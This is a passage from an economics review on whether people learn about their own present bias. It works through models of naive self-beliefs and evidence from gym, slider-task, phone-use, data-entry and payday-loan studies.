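If his need for free time varies in the same way in both parts of the day, the two errors cancel exactly. He comes to overestimate the average value of his free time in the evening by a factor of β̂/β, or 0.9/0.7. Present bias multiplies that estimate by 0.7, so the true average value ends up with a weight of 0.9, as he always believed. If he were fully naive, with a β̂ of 1, he would act as though he had no present bias. More naivety would make him better off, and his forecasts would again be correct.

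This result depends on how steeply the value of his evenings changes with his usual busyness. If the relationship were twice as steep, the overestimate would be (0.9/0.7)², and he would give the evening a weight of 1.16 and do too much of the work early. Heidhues and colleagues show that such overshooting can be arbitrarily harmful, so the theory does not imply in general that naive procrastinators gain or that they lose by misreading themselves.

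### Can a person believe in β̂ for ever?

Everything so far assumes that the student never doubts his β̂. Heidhues and colleagues argue that people often hold flattering views of themselves, and that adults who are still naive have had plenty of chances to learn, so their naivety must be stubborn. They treat this belief as fixed to keep the mathematics manageable, but concede that people do revise such beliefs. They suggest that people may give good news about themselves more weight than bad.

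This defence is partly circular. The theory is meant to explain why naivety lasts, so lasting naivety cannot also be the evidence that people never revise β̂. The theory does show how someone with a fixed β̂ could make sense of his life, but it doesn't explain why he would never revise β̂ when he revises all his other beliefs.

Ba (2021), in *Robust Misspecified Models and Paradigm Shifts*, asks when a person would abandon a wrong theory for a better one. The person in Ba's model uses one theory at a time and switches when a rival explains the evidence better by more than some threshold. A wrong theory can survive against every rival, including the true one, if two conditions hold. The theory must eventually predict perfectly what the person sees while acting on it, and she must have given the version that does so a high enough probability from the start. If she switches only when a rival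 fits 20 times better, that probability must be more than one in 20.

The student's theory meets the condition on accuracy. Once he has settled, a β of 0.9 with parties of quality 16 and a β of 0.7 with parties of quality 12 both imply that he will stay for 7 hours, so further parties cannot help him choose between them. The only lasting evidence against his theory is that he did not originally expect parties to be as good as 16. How strong that evidence is depends on how sure he was of 12. With normally distributed uncertainty, and if he always acts on his best guess, his entire experience favours the truth by a factor of

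exp[½(4/d)²]

where d is the standard deviation of his initial belief about Θ. If d is 4, so that he knew little about parties, the factor is about 1.6. If d is 2 it is 7.4, and if d is 1 it is about 3,000. With a threshold of 20, he would typically keep his theory for ever if d were 2 or more and give it up if d were 1. People should therefore find it easiest to misread themselves in activities that they know little about at first.

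Ba's result also reverses the asymmetry that Ali found. Ba shows that overconfidence about ability is more likely to persist than underconfidence when output depends on both ability and circumstances. More evidence of their weakness does not correct optimists if they can attribute it to something else.

The case against a fixed β̂ is strongest when one looks across a whole life. The student needs separate excuses for parties, diets and late essays, whereas a β of 0.7 would explain all of them. If the evidence from each activity favours the truth by only 1.6 to 1, the combined evidence from six unrelated activities favours it by about 20 to 1, and from ten by about 150 to 1. He can ignore this only if he never considers the activities together. O'Donoghue and Rabin suspected this habit when they wrote that people fail to apply general lessons to particular cases.

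The student might not notice his mistake. Gagnon-Bartsch, Rabin and Schwartzstein (2023), in *Channeled Attention and Stable Errors*, suppose that people neglect information that is irrelevant under their own theory, with naivety about present bias as one example. Someone who is sure of his β̂ has no reason to look for a pattern in his failures. He will notice his mistake only if the information he considers important shows that something is wrong. In Lanzani (2025), *Dynamic Concern for Misspecification*, people worry that all their theories may be wrong, but they worry less when those theories explain the past better. By that reasoning, the student should doubt his theories most in his first few weeks, when his forecasts are least accurate, and less as his forecasts improve.

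Other people's experience might undermine a naive person's view of himself even if his own does not. Fudenberg and Lanzani (2023), in *Which misspecifications persist?*, study theories that pass from one generation to the next and spread when they lead to better actions. By that logic, naivety should become less common where it leads people to act against their own interests, but it might spread where it gets work done early. This would require people to adopt the self-image of those who do well, which is hard for others to see.

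The student could also discover his mistake by keeping a diary of how good each party seemed at the time. Heidhues and colleagues show that someone who remembered these impressions would learn the true value of Θ even with the wrong β̂. The student would find that parties average 12, go back to expecting to stay 3 hours, and keep staying for 5 with no obvious excuse. But he has no reason to keep a diary, because he thinks he can work out how good a party was from how long he stayed. He would learn nothing from a record of his hours, like the attendance graph that gym members saw, because he already remembers them.

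Even a diary might fail in a variant of the theory where the student never has access to his reasons. He feels only an urge to stay, and takes it for a sign of how good the party is. On an average night, a man with a β of 0.7 feels the same urge as a man with a β of 0.9 would feel at a party that impressed him four units more. The student would then write down 16 while the party was still going on, and nothing in the diary would contradict his view of himself. Researchers could test for this by asking people to rate an activity while they are doing it and again some weeks later. If people forget their reasons, they should rate a harmful pleasure higher later than they did at the time. If they never knew their reasons, both ratings should be too high. Only a measure that does not depend on people's accounts could show that.

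## Whether predictions improve with repetition

Under two of the four views, a person's prediction gap should shrink as she keeps forecasting her own behaviour. It should shrink whether experience corrects her naivety or she draws the wrong lesson, like the student who learned how long he stays at parties but not why. Under the other two views, she puts off thinking about her failures or forgets them, so the gap should last.

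Researchers have followed people's forecasts, or choices that depend on them, for between three weeks and 13 months. Participants learned quickly in one experiment and more slowly in one workplace, but elsewhere they kept making much the same mistake. The amount of experience explains little of this difference. Whether people could easily see that they had been wrong mattered more.

### One session of work

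Le Yaouanq and Schwardmann tested learning most directly, in an experiment with 187 participants in Munich. On two dates about a week apart, participants could do a dull job online. Each screen had 40 sliders to drag to given positions, which took about three and a half minutes. Participants could complete up to 40 screens and stop at any time. The first five screens earned €5 and the next five €4, and the rate kept falling until the last five earned 10 cents. The researchers counted 20 screens, a little over an hour's work, as high effort.

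A few days before the first work date, participants said how many screens they would commit to if they could. They also forecast their effort by dividing 100 points among four outcomes: high effort on both dates, on neither, on the first only or on the second only. Two days after the first work date, they again chose a commitment and made a forecast, for the second date only. To make people take the commitments seriously, the researchers enforced one in twenty. They excluded the 19 participants whose commitments were enforced, leaving a sample of 168.

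| | First work date | Second work date |
|---|---|---|
| Would commit to high effort | 70.2% | 58.3% |
| Average forecast a few days before | 63.9% | 53.7% |
| Made a high effort | 53.6% | 43.5% |

On both dates, participants worked less than they had wanted to and foresaw only part of the shortfall, but their forecasts improved after one session. Before doing any work, they put the chance of high effort on the second date at 61.4 per cent. After the first session, they lowered it to 53.7 per cent, which reduced the gap between their forecast and what they did from 18 percentage points to 10.

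To judge whether participants should have learned more, Le Yaouanq and Schwardmann calculated how much evidence one session gave about later effort. Of the 90 participants who made a high effort on the first date, 66 (73.3 per cent) did so again on the second. Of the other 78, only 7 (9 per cent) made a high effort on the second date. So 66 of the 73 participants who made a high effort on the second date had also done so on the first, compared with 24 of the other 95. High effort on the first date was therefore 3.6 times as likely among participants who made a high effort on the second as among those who did not, while low effort on the first date was only 0.13 times as likely.

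Bayes' rule multiplies the starting odds by these ratios. A belief of 61.4 per cent corresponds to odds of 0.614/0.386, or 1.59. After a good session the odds should rise to 1.59 × 3.58 = 5.69, a probability of 85 per cent. After a poor one they should fall to 1.59 × 0.128 = 0.20, or 17 per cent. Le Yaouanq and Schwardmann report the same benchmarks (85.0 and 16.9 per cent). Their average, weighted by the number of people in each group, is 53.4 per cent.

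Participants' actual forecasts were 83.6 per cent after a good session and 19.2 per cent after a poor one, for an overall average of 53.7 per cent. Neither forecast differs significantly from the benchmark. The average forecast fell because more people had a poor first session than had expected to. If 63.9 per cent had worked hard on the first date, as they had forecast, the same forecasts after good and poor sessions would have averaged about 60 per cent.

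By this standard, the remaining gap of 10 points comes from participants' initial optimism. The size of their revisions implies that they gave their starting beliefs only about as much weight as six-tenths of a session. If they continued to weigh the evidence in this way, and 43.5 per cent of them worked hard each time, five sessions would reduce a gap of 18 points to about 2. In the 2022 version of their paper, Le Yaouanq and Schwardmann conclude that updating of this kind would eliminate naivety in the long run. If so, it is unclear why people outside the laboratory, who have had far more than five chances to learn, would still be naive.

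### What improved and what did not

The forecasts improved less than the fall from 18 points to 10 suggests. On average, participants overestimated their chance of a high effort by 10.3 points shortly before the first work date and by 10.2 points shortly before the second. Their forecasts had come down by about 10 points, but so had their effort. At the outset, they had expected to work hard almost as often on the second date as on the first, and they did not foresee how far their effort would drop.

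Participants got better at predicting whether they would work hard. A participant who put her chance of working hard at 70 per cent would be off by 30 points if she did and by 70 if she didn't. On this measure, the average error in forecasts for the second date fell from 31.7 points to 18.4 after one session. People who were going to slack off became much more likely to expect it.

The comparison with Bayes' rule also has a weakness. It starts everyone at the average belief of about 61 per cent, but participants' beliefs already differed in ways that matched their later behaviour. Those who went on to do little on the first date had predicted about a 37 per cent chance of high effort on the second, compared with about 79 per cent among those who went on to work hard. Much of the final difference between the two groups therefore existed before anyone began the slider task. Participants' final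 beliefs were close to what Bayes' rule implies after one session for someone who started at the average, but this does not show that each participant revised by the right amount.

Other explanations for the result are less worrying. Participants probably did not make high forecasts to push themselves to work. The researchers paid for accuracy only half the time, chosen at random after the forecasts, and people who could earn that payment worked no harder than the others. Selective dropout cannot explain the result either, since only three people who started the experiment later missed a session. But anyone who missed a session lost all their pay, which may have deterred the least reliable people from joining.

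### Changing the task

Participants might have learned something that applied only to sliders. Le Yaouanq and Schwardmann therefore had 80 of the 168 participants count the zeroes in grids of ones and zeroes on the second date instead. Everyone had practised both tasks and knew from the start which one they would be doing.

The first session predicted the second less well when the job changed. When the job stayed the same, people who later worked hard were 5.1 times as likely as people who didn't to have had a good first session. When the job changed, they were only 2.8 times as likely. Someone using Bayes' rule should therefore have reacted less strongly to the first session if she was about to change jobs.

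Participants did about equally well whether they kept the same job or changed jobs. Those who kept the same job finished 4.1 points above the benchmark on average, and those who changed finished 0.8 points below it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Average forecasts fell by similar amounts, 6.5 points for those who kept the same job and 5.7 points for those who changed.

People can therefore apply what they learn about themselves to another task, at least one much like the first. Both jobs were dull, took place on the same website and paid the same rates. Moving sliders and counting zeroes are much more alike than going to the gym and filing a tax return. Someone who blamed her poor first session on the tedium of screen work, rather than on her present bias, would also have lowered her forecast for counting zeroes.

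### How little people expect to learn

The points that participants divided among the four outcomes also show how much they expected to learn. For example, a participant might give 50 points to high effort on both dates, 10 to high effort on the first only, 15 to high effort on the second only and 25 to high effort on neither. Her forecast of high effort on the second date is 65 per cent. If her effort is low on the first date, her own points imply that this forecast should fall to 15/(15 + 25), or 37.5 per cent.

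Le Yaouanq and Schwardmann made this calculation for 152 participants. The other 16 had assigned zero probability to what they then did on the first date, so Bayes' rule could not be applied to their answers.

| Forecast of high effort on the second date | After a poor first session | After a good first session |
|---|---|---|
| Before any work | 37.3% | 79.4% |
| What their own answers implied they would think afterwards | 29.6% | 80.6% |
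| What they thought afterwards | 17.8% | 83.8% |
| Share who made a high effort | 7.4% | 75.3% |

Participants who did little on the first date lowered their forecasts by about 20 points, although their earlier answers implied a fall of only 8. Le Yaouanq and Schwardmann measured the value of this learning by how much it improved a participant's chance of winning the €3 prize for an accurate forecast. Participants' answers implied an improvement of 0.6 percentage points, but the actual improvement was 4.8.

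People who expect to learn so little have less reason to experiment. For instance, after one lapse, Ali's patient Planner should leave the Doer free once more, because the expected benefit of what he would learn (0.046) is nearly eight times what he gives up by doing so (0.006). If he expected only an eighth of that benefit, he would commit at once and might never discover that his Doer was strong.

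The same mistake could weaken the personal rules that Bénabou and Tirole describe. A jogger who sees little connection between today's run and next week's has less reason to worry about skipping today's. Le Yaouanq and Schwardmann suggest this is one reason such rules are hard to use, but they did not test whether people who expect to learn more also control themselves better.

### A month at the gym

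Acland and Levy (2014), in *Naiveté, Projection Bias, and Habit Formation in Gym Attendance*, also asked people for the same forecast twice, but with a month in between. The participants were 111 students and staff at Berkeley who did not go to a gym regularly. Nearly half had not visited the campus gym in the previous 37 weeks. They offered about half of the participants $100 to go twice a week for four weeks. Just before and just after those four weeks, everyone forecast how often they would go in five particular weeks later in the term.

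The first forecasts were between 2.5 and 5.5 times too high, depending on how Acland and Levy measured them and on whether participants would receive a small reward for each visit. Participants lowered their second forecasts by about 0.7 visits a week on average, but these were still two to four times too high.

The predictions might have improved partly because the five weeks were closer. To check, Acland and Levy compared forecasts made equally far ahead, early and late in the study, and found almost the same fall. They suggest that participants overestimated their free time at the start of term and then became more realistic. In *Why Do We Procrastinate?*, Breig, Gibson and Shrader (2019) treat this kind of optimism as an alternative to present bias in explaining procrastination more generally.

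In an earlier version of the gym paper, Acland and Levy (2013) wrote that they could rule out a gradual improvement in how well people predicted their present bias. Their test rules out an effect of the date drawing nearer, but it does not rule out gradual improvement, because a month of experience could have taught people about their self-control as well as their timetables. In the later version, they say only that many explanations are possible.

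The small improvement is less surprising given that participants made both forecasts before the first of the five weeks began. When they made the second, they had not yet seen the first one prove wrong. The month between forecasts also taught the paid group little about whether they would go to the gym without the $100, although four-fifths of them made all eight visits. In Munich, by contrast, participants forecast their effort, worked under the same pay scheme and then forecast again.

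Acland and Levy lost only nine of their original 120 participants. Six dropped out and three had incomplete data. As in Munich, too few people dropped out to affect the results much.

### Mistakes too small to notice

Augenblick and Rabin estimate that participants in their seven-week transcription experiment understood at most 24 per cent of their present bias. In another version of the abstract, they put the figure at 9 to 18 per cent.

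These estimates combine all seven weeks, so they cannot show whether the forecasts were improving. But they do put an upper limit on how fast people were learning. If participants had started out fully naive, made one forecast a week and learned as quickly as people seemed to in Munich, they would have understood about 70 per cent of their bias on average over the seven weeks, nearly three times the highest estimate.

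The size of the mistake may be one reason for the difference. In the transcription experiment, someone who had expected to do 40 tasks would typically do 35 or 36. To learn from this, she would have to remember what she had forecast for that wage and decide that the shortfall was not just the result of an off day. In Munich, people could easily remember whether they had completed 20 screens, and this was a good guide to what they would do the following week.

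Another difference is that Le Yaouanq and Schwardmann asked participants for probabilities, whereas Augenblick and Rabin asked for a single number of tasks. Le Yaouanq and Schwardmann suggest that this may be why their participants seemed less naive to begin with. Someone who thinks she will probably do 40 tasks can express her doubts in probabilities, but not in a single number.

Phone users also make small mistakes in predicting their own use, and they keep making them even when reminded of their recent use. Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2021), in *Digital Addiction*, surveyed about 2,000 American adults four times, three weeks apart. An app on each participant's phone recorded time spent on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers. In every survey, the researchers told participants how much they had recently used these before asking them to predict their future use.

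People in the control group, who had no tools or payments to help them cut down, underestimated their use every time. Their forecasts for the next three weeks were on average 6.1 minutes a day, or about 4 per cent, too low. Their use hardly changed during the study, so they could have done better by repeating the figure they had just seen. When the researchers raised the reward for an accurate forecast from $1 to $5, people made slightly smaller errors but did not raise their forecasts on average.

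A gap of 4 per cent is much smaller than the errors of the gym-goers in Berkeley, which may be largely because the reminder gave everyone an accurate starting point. But when Allcott and colleagues gave people a tool for limiting their own screen time, use of these apps fell by only 22 minutes a day. If that reduction is a fair measure of how much people overuse their phones by their own standards, the 6.1 minutes that users failed to foresee were more than a quarter of their overuse, even though they had been reminded of their past use.

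The phone users were good at predicting other things about themselves. The researchers offered some participants $2.50 for every hour they cut from their phone use over three weeks. People predicted that they would cut down by 52 minutes a day, and they cut down by 56. They also correctly predicted that they would keep using their phones less after the payments stopped, whereas Acland and Levy's participants seem not to have foreseen that a month of paid gym visits would lead them to go more often afterwards. This is probably because the phone users had years of daily experience with the activity they were predicting, while most of Acland and Levy's participants were new to the gym.

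About 5.6 per cent of phone users left after learning which group they were in, and Allcott and colleagues analysed only those who stayed to the end. The average covers nearly 2,000 people, so it would have changed little even if everyone who left had been unusually good or bad at forecasting.

Both the phone users and the gym members who saw graphs of their attendance had a clear record of what they had done, but to recognise a repeated error, a person also needs to know what she predicted. A trial registered by Koepcke (2022), *Choice Misprediction*, would provide this information. It adapts Augenblick and Rabin's task to five sessions a few days apart, with 100 to 120 participants. From the third session on, participants learn how accurate earlier forecasts were. Half see their own accuracy first and half see the group average, and they swap in the fourth session. They also have to explain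 why the forecasts went wrong.

This order would let Koepcke compare learning from one's own mistakes with learning from other people's, which Carrera and colleagues could not separate in their gym experiment. Participants are also uncertain how long the sentences they transcribe will be, and they say what they would do for each length. Koepcke can therefore distinguish people who misjudge how hard the work will be from people who misjudge how much of it they will do. The registration, last updated in December 2022, lists no results.

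### Workers who set their own targets

The best evidence of learning over a long period comes from choices, not forecasts. *Self-Control at Work* (Kaur, Kremer and Mullainathan, 2015) reports a 13-month experiment with full-time data-entry workers in India. There were 102 workers in the sample, according to J-PAL's *The Impact of Commitment Contracts on Workplace Productivity in India*. The firm paid them weekly, at a fixed rate for each field they entered accurately.

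The researchers randomly varied which day of the week was payday. Workers produced 8 per cent more on paydays than at the beginning of the pay week, about the same increase as a 24 per cent rise in the rate of pay would produce. Present bias can explain this, because on payday the reward comes almost immediately after the effort. Ordinary impatience could explain it only if workers discounted the future by 4 per cent a day. The size of a worker's payday effect is therefore a rough measure of her present bias that does not depend on what she believes about herself.

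On randomly chosen days, workers could also set a target. They earned the normal rate if they reached it, but only half the rate on all of that day's work if they fell short. A target could never raise a worker's pay for a given amount of work, so the only reason to set one was to make herself work harder. Workers chose targets 36 per cent of the time.

If workers know how present-biased they are, those with large payday effects should choose targets most often. Early on, many workers seemed to be just trying out the targets. Over the whole experiment, workers with above-average payday effects were 13.8 percentage points more likely than the others to choose one, according to J-PAL. After two months of experience, the difference was 20.6 points, or 73 per cent, which implies that the two groups chose targets about 49 and 28 per cent of the time.

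The payday effects did not change with experience, so the workers had not become more patient. Their choices had come to fit their unchanged bias, as one would expect if they were learning about it. They had plenty of clear evidence to learn from, because they could see their output every day and lost half a day's pay when they missed a target.

But workers may also have learned about the targets. Among those with large payday effects, the ones who chose a target produced 28 per cent more as a result. Such a worker could notice that she earned more on days with a target and keep choosing them, without forming any view of her self-control. She would then behave like a sophisticated person at this firm, but might not think of setting a target at home. Kaur and colleagues did not ask workers to forecast their output, so their results cannot show whether β̂ had changed.

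One finding also fits poorly with present bias. Workers chose targets about equally often the evening before and on the morning of the working day, but present bias should make them keener to choose them the evening before, when the effort is further off. Kaur and colleagues think this is because by morning workers knew more about how the day would go, such as how long their commute had taken and how fast the network was. When there was little such uncertainty, workers chose targets more often the evening before. They found this pattern only after looking at the results, so it needs a new test.

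Phone users could also try a commitment repeatedly, and 78 per cent of those who received the screen-time tool still had binding limits in place more than three weeks after the last survey. People who keep a commitment that they can adjust or drop at any time probably find it useful. A single decision to accept a gym contract is much weaker evidence that someone finds a commitment useful.

### Repetition without learning

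People can repeatedly observe their own choices without using what they observe. In *Noisy Foresight* (Chakraborty and Kendall, 2022), participants had to anticipate only their own choices. According to the University of Miami's *Why people struggle to predict their own future decisions*, they started with a dollar and decided how much of it to put into an uncertain project, then learned how the project was doing and could withdraw their money.

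Participants almost always chose correctly at the second step, which protected them from the worst outcome. But when deciding how much to invest, about 60 per cent reacted to the size of a loss they would never accept. They kept doing this for 20 or more rounds, and Kendall describes them as showing "very little learning".

This experiment concerns foresight in general, not present bias. Participants faced no temptation at the second step, and they made the choice they should have wanted to make. Their mistake was also the opposite of naivety, which means trusting one's future self too much. They invested as though their future selves might choose badly. In the model that best fitted the 2022 data, people expect to make more mistakes when the options differ less in value. According to the University of Miami's account, people also treated future payoffs as smaller than they were because they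 found them hard to imagine, not because they preferred to have money sooner.

The result is still relevant to learning about self-control, because it rules out the idea that enough repetition always corrects people's beliefs about themselves. Participants got perfect evidence about their later choices every few minutes. But a person who invests too little doesn't see anything go wrong. She makes a smaller profit than she could have, but has no broken plan to make her look for the reason.

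The researchers in Munich asked participants how likely they were to work hard, let them work, and asked again two days later. Few people are asked this in ordinary life. If learning about oneself takes deliberate effort, as Christensen and Murooka assume, the second survey may have prompted that effort. In that case, the experiment would overstate how much people learn without being prompted. To test whether stating a prediction helps people learn from getting it wrong, an experiment could ask only half the participants for a forecast before the first session and ask everyone for one after it.

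### People who learn and leave

Few people left the experiments in Munich and Berkeley or the phone study. Outside experiments, people often leave because of what they learn about themselves. Someone who realises that she will never go to the gym cancels her membership, so she is missing from any later count of the members who learned.

Suppose 100 people join a gym expecting to go often, but none do. Each month, one in ten of the remaining members realises the mistake and cancels. After a year, 72 have learned and left, and the other 28 are as naive as when they joined. Someone who surveyed only those 28 would wrongly conclude that people learn nothing from a year's experience.

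DellaVigna and Malmendier's study of gym contracts avoids part of this problem. As Acland and Levy point out, its evidence for naivety is that members cancel late, not that they choose an expensive contract. Someone aware of her present bias might also choose that contract, to encourage herself to go. A late cancellation is evidence that the member learned slowly or put off cancelling, but it also shows that she eventually acted.

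These members received frequent feedback, but it was easy to ignore. A monthly fee is the same however often a member goes, so to see how wrong she was, she has to count her visits and work out the price of each. If she paid per visit, she would see the total change with her attendance. Le Yaouanq and Schwardmann suggest that people who expected to learn would start by paying per visit, even if they were too optimistic, and would sign a long contract only once they knew how often they went. People who do not expect to learn see no point in a trial period, so they choose the contract that makes their mistakes harder to notice.

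The same problem affects Sial and colleagues' study of long-standing gym members. Some members who had learned that they would not go may already have left. Others may have learned and stayed, since membership may still be worthwhile for someone who knows she will go only once a week. The forecasts in the study show that some people can remain naive after years of experience, but not how common this is among everyone who joined.

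In a workplace, departures could have the opposite effect. If data-entry workers who kept choosing targets they could not reach had left within two months, the remaining workers' choices would have matched their payday effects more closely, even if nobody had learned anything. Comparing the same workers in their first weeks and in later months would distinguish learning from the effect of departures. For gyms, researchers would need to keep asking people who cancel for forecasts, including forecasts about any exercise they take up next.

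## Whether people learn about the bias or only about the situation

Payday borrowers get clearer feedback than gym members who pay a monthly fee. A payday loan is a small loan that falls due on the borrower's next payday, and a typical one costs $15 in interest for every $100 borrowed for two weeks. Someone who meant to get out of debt but borrows again pays the interest again. Most regular borrowers predict their own borrowing correctly. They may have learned how present-biased they are, or only what usually happens when the loan falls due.

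### What payday borrowers expect

Allcott, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Are High-Interest Loans Predatory?*, surveyed customers at 41 stores of a large lender in Indiana between January and March 2019. Customers answered on a tablet, usually just before or after taking out a loan. The researchers analysed responses from 1,205 people, excluding those who failed an attention or comprehension check or gave contradictory answers. These borrowers had an average income of about $34,000 a year and an average loan of $373. Indiana lenders must report every payday loan to a central database, so the researchers could see whether participants borrowed again from any payday lender in the state.

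Each borrower first estimated the chance that she would take out another payday loan in the next eight weeks. She then read about an offer of $100, to be paid about 12 weeks later if she took out no payday loan in those eight weeks, and estimated the chance again as if she had the offer. Finally, she chose several times between the offer and a guaranteed sum paid on the same date. If she preferred the offer to $50 but preferred $60 to the offer, it was worth between $50 and $60 to her. To give people a reason to choose carefully, the researchers honoured one of these choices for about one participant in fifty. They gave the $100 offer to 44 per cent of participants and nothing to the 54 per cent in the control group.

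The researchers did not pay borrowers for accurate forecasts, because a borrower who thinks she borrows too much could have used the payment to commit herself to borrowing less.

On average, borrowers put their chance of borrowing again at 70 per cent, and 74 per cent of the control group borrowed again. Those who had taken out three or fewer loans from this lender in the previous six months, about a quarter of the sample, underestimated their chance by 20 percentage points. The other three quarters were right on average.

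Experts had wrongly expected borrowers to underestimate their chance of borrowing again. Before publishing the results, Allcott and colleagues surveyed 103 people who knew about payday lending or behavioural economics, most of them university economists. They told them that about 70 per cent of borrowers would borrow again and asked what borrowers themselves would predict. The average guess was 40 per cent.

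### From the answers to β and β̂

Borrowers valued the $100 offer at $52 on average. They thought they had a 50 per cent chance of staying out of debt with the offer, so they expected to collect $50. But a person who thought she had no self-control problem would have valued it at only about $40. She would expect the offer to lower her chance of borrowing by 20 percentage points, because she would give up some loans she otherwise wanted. Those loans would each be worth less than $100 to her, or about $50 on average, so she would subtract 20 per cent of $50, or $10, from the $50 she expected to collect. The $12 difference between the two valuations is the behaviour change premium.

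The premium gives an estimate of β̂. With the interest that Indiana allows, the average borrower owed about $427. She expects to give that debt a weight of only β̂ when she decides whether to borrow again, although in advance she wants to count it in full. Each loan the offer prevents is therefore worth (1 − β̂) times the debt to her in advance, and the formula adds half of the $100 at stake:

12 = (1 − β̂) × (427 + 50) × 0.2

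This gives a β̂ of about 0.87.

The researchers find β by converting the forecasting error into money. Borrowers thought that $100 would change their chance of borrowing by 20 points, so an error of 4 points corresponds to $20. They borrowed as often as they would have expected to if someone had paid them $20 to do it. The ratio of β to β̂ is then (427 − 20)/427, or about 0.95, which makes β about 0.83.

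These are the estimates for the whole sample if borrowers do not mind risk. Yet they did mind it: they valued a coin flip for $100 at only $42. Someone who dislikes risk would value the uncertain $100 offer at less than its average payout, so the same $52 implies a greater wish to change her behaviour. Allcott and colleagues therefore also calculated estimates that allow for risk aversion:

| | Three or fewer recent loans | Four or more recent loans |
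|---|---|---|
| β̂, ignoring risk aversion | 0.92 | 0.86 |
| β, ignoring risk aversion | 0.73 | 0.86 |
| β̂, allowing for risk aversion | 0.78 | 0.75 |
| β, allowing for risk aversion | 0.70 | 0.75 |

Experienced borrowers look fully sophisticated by either method. In an earlier version of the paper, Allcott and colleagues wrote that borrowers appear to learn with experience.

### The wrong number moved

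If borrowers had learned their present bias, β would have stayed at 0.73 and β̂ would have fallen to the same value. Heidhues and colleagues point out that the estimates are closer to the reverse. Without accounting for risk aversion, β̂ is 0.06 lower among experienced borrowers, but β is 0.13 higher. Learning about their own bias does not make people more patient, so the higher β needs another explanation.

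Heidhues and colleagues propose that experienced borrowers have learned the wrong lesson. A borrower who keeps taking out loans she had not expected to need may conclude that her expenses are usually more pressing than she had thought, when the real reason is that she underweights the cost of repaying. Heidhues and colleagues prove that a researcher who uses forecasts and payments to measure β (her present bias) and β̂ (her belief about that bias) will conclude that she is sophisticated, meaning aware of her bias.

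The student who stays too long at parties shows how this happens. His β is 0.7, his β̂ is 0.9, and each hour does him 10 units of harm later. Suppose an observer knows how harmful an hour is and assumes that the student knows how much he enjoys parties. She finds out how long he expects to stay, how long he actually stays, and how much he would pay in advance to leave slightly earlier than he otherwise would.

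| | Expects to stay | Stays | Would pay per hour to leave earlier | Observer's estimate of β̂ | Observer's estimate of β |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At his first party | 3 hours | 5 hours | 1 | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| After many parties | 7 hours | 7 hours | 1 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| If he had learned his β | 5 hours | 5 hours | 3 | 0.7 | 0.7 |

The student thinks he will leave when the pleasure of staying has fallen to 9, because he expects to count the harm as 9 by then. In advance he counts it as 10, so he would pay 1 per hour to leave a little earlier. The observer sets that payment equal to (1 − β̂) × 10 and correctly infers a β̂ of 0.9. This calculation doesn't depend on how good he thinks parties are, so she gets the same answer after many parties.

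She gets β wrong. At first the student stays two hours longer than he expected, and she correctly infers that β̂ exceeds β by 2/10. After many parties he makes no forecasting error, so she concludes that β is also 0.9. To explain why someone with that β would stay for 7 hours, she must assume that the average party quality is 16. The true average is 12, but the student also believes it is 16, so her conclusions fit everything she has observed.

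Collecting more data of the same kind would not help her, since she already has unlimited data in the proof. She would also think he needs little help, because she would calculate that he gains only 1 unit per hour by leaving earlier. In fact, he would gain 5 by skipping the last hour, which brings him 5 units of pleasure and 10 of harm.

The payments in the table suggest a way to distinguish the two accounts. A student who had learned his β would pay three times his original amount to leave earlier, whereas one who had learned the wrong lesson would pay the same as before. The payday borrowers fall in between. If they had learned a β of 0.73, the discount they expected to apply to their debts, 1 − β̂, would have risen from 0.08 to 0.27. Experienced borrowers expected a discount of 0.14, about a third of the way there.

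Allowing for risk aversion weakens the case against learning. With this adjustment, β is estimated at 0.70 for inexperienced borrowers, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.52 to 0.75, and at 0.75 for experienced ones. A shared β of about 0.75 is only just compatible with both estimates, and if the groups do share it, β̂ might have fallen from 0.78 to the true value. Allcott and colleagues suspect that the adjustment is too strong, because it implies that owing an extra $100 makes one more dollar worth 64 per cent more to a borrower. Still, the pattern that Heidhues and colleagues rely on is clear only if borrowers do not mind risk.

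### The $100 that hardly worked

Borrowers expected the $100 reward for not borrowing to reduce their chance of borrowing from 70 to 50 per cent. Of those offered it, 70 per cent still borrowed, only about 4 percentage points fewer than in the control group. Heidhues and colleagues cite this as further support for their theory. People who borrow lose the reward later, and naive people should overestimate how much they will respond to later costs.

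The theory predicts an error in this direction, but probably a much smaller one. In the party example, the student overestimates his response by the ratio of β̂ to β, which for the inexperienced borrowers would be 0.92/0.73, or about 1.3. The payday borrowers overestimated theirs by a factor of about five. Because only some 530 people received the offer and 650 were in the control group, the true effect could have been as large as about 9 points, but the borrowers would still have expected more than twice that. The theory allows for larger errors in other settings, but it does not explain why the error is so large here.

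Forgetting may explain more of the overestimate. Participants claimed 76 per cent of the $10 gift cards they were sent the day after the survey for taking part, but only 44 per cent of the $100 cards they had earned by staying out of debt. The researchers had sent two emails mentioning the reward. If people forgot about it and had not foreseen that they would, they would overestimate its effect even if they knew their β exactly. Payday lenders in Indiana also charge the same maximum prices, so borrowers have little chance to learn how they respond to a change in price. Some participants may have exaggerated the effect to please the researchers.

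Experience did not improve forecasts made with the offer in mind. Allcott and colleagues conclude that learning is specific to the context and kind of error, so borrowers may know their present bias under normal conditions but not how easily they forget something unfamiliar. J-PAL's *Understanding Borrowers' Decisions* gives a similar interpretation.

The misattribution account does not predict this result either. If the harm from each hour rose from 10 to 12 before his first party, the student would expect to stay for 1.2 hours but actually stay for 3.6, an error of 2.4 hours. If it rose only after many parties, he would expect to stay for 5.2 hours but actually stay for 5.6, an error of 0.4. Experience should therefore make his forecasts under the new incentive more accurate too, though not perfect. The payday borrowers' forecasts did not improve, but only about 130 inexperienced borrowers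 had the offer, so the comparison is imprecise.

### Learning the cost, or leaving

In the 2020 version with these estimates, Allcott and colleagues suggest two other reasons why β appears to be higher among experienced borrowers.

Perhaps both groups are equally present-biased, but only the experienced borrowers know how hard it is to find $427 out of one pay packet. If a new borrower underestimates that hardship, she will be too optimistic about repaying, and the method will wrongly count her whole error as naivety about β. Suppose her true β is 0.86, like that of the experienced borrowers, and her β̂ is 0.92. Underestimating the hardship of repaying by about 15 per cent would then explain the rest of her forecasting error. On this view, experience mainly teaches her how hard repaying is, and she had little to learn about her own bias.

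This is close to the misattribution account, in which people also revise their beliefs about the activity, but there the revised beliefs are false. A borrower who has learned what repaying costs is better informed, while one who has blamed her borrowing on unusually pressing needs is now wrong about her needs as well as her β. Researchers cannot tell these two borrowers apart from their forecasts and payments, so they would need a separate measure of need, such as records of bills and income.

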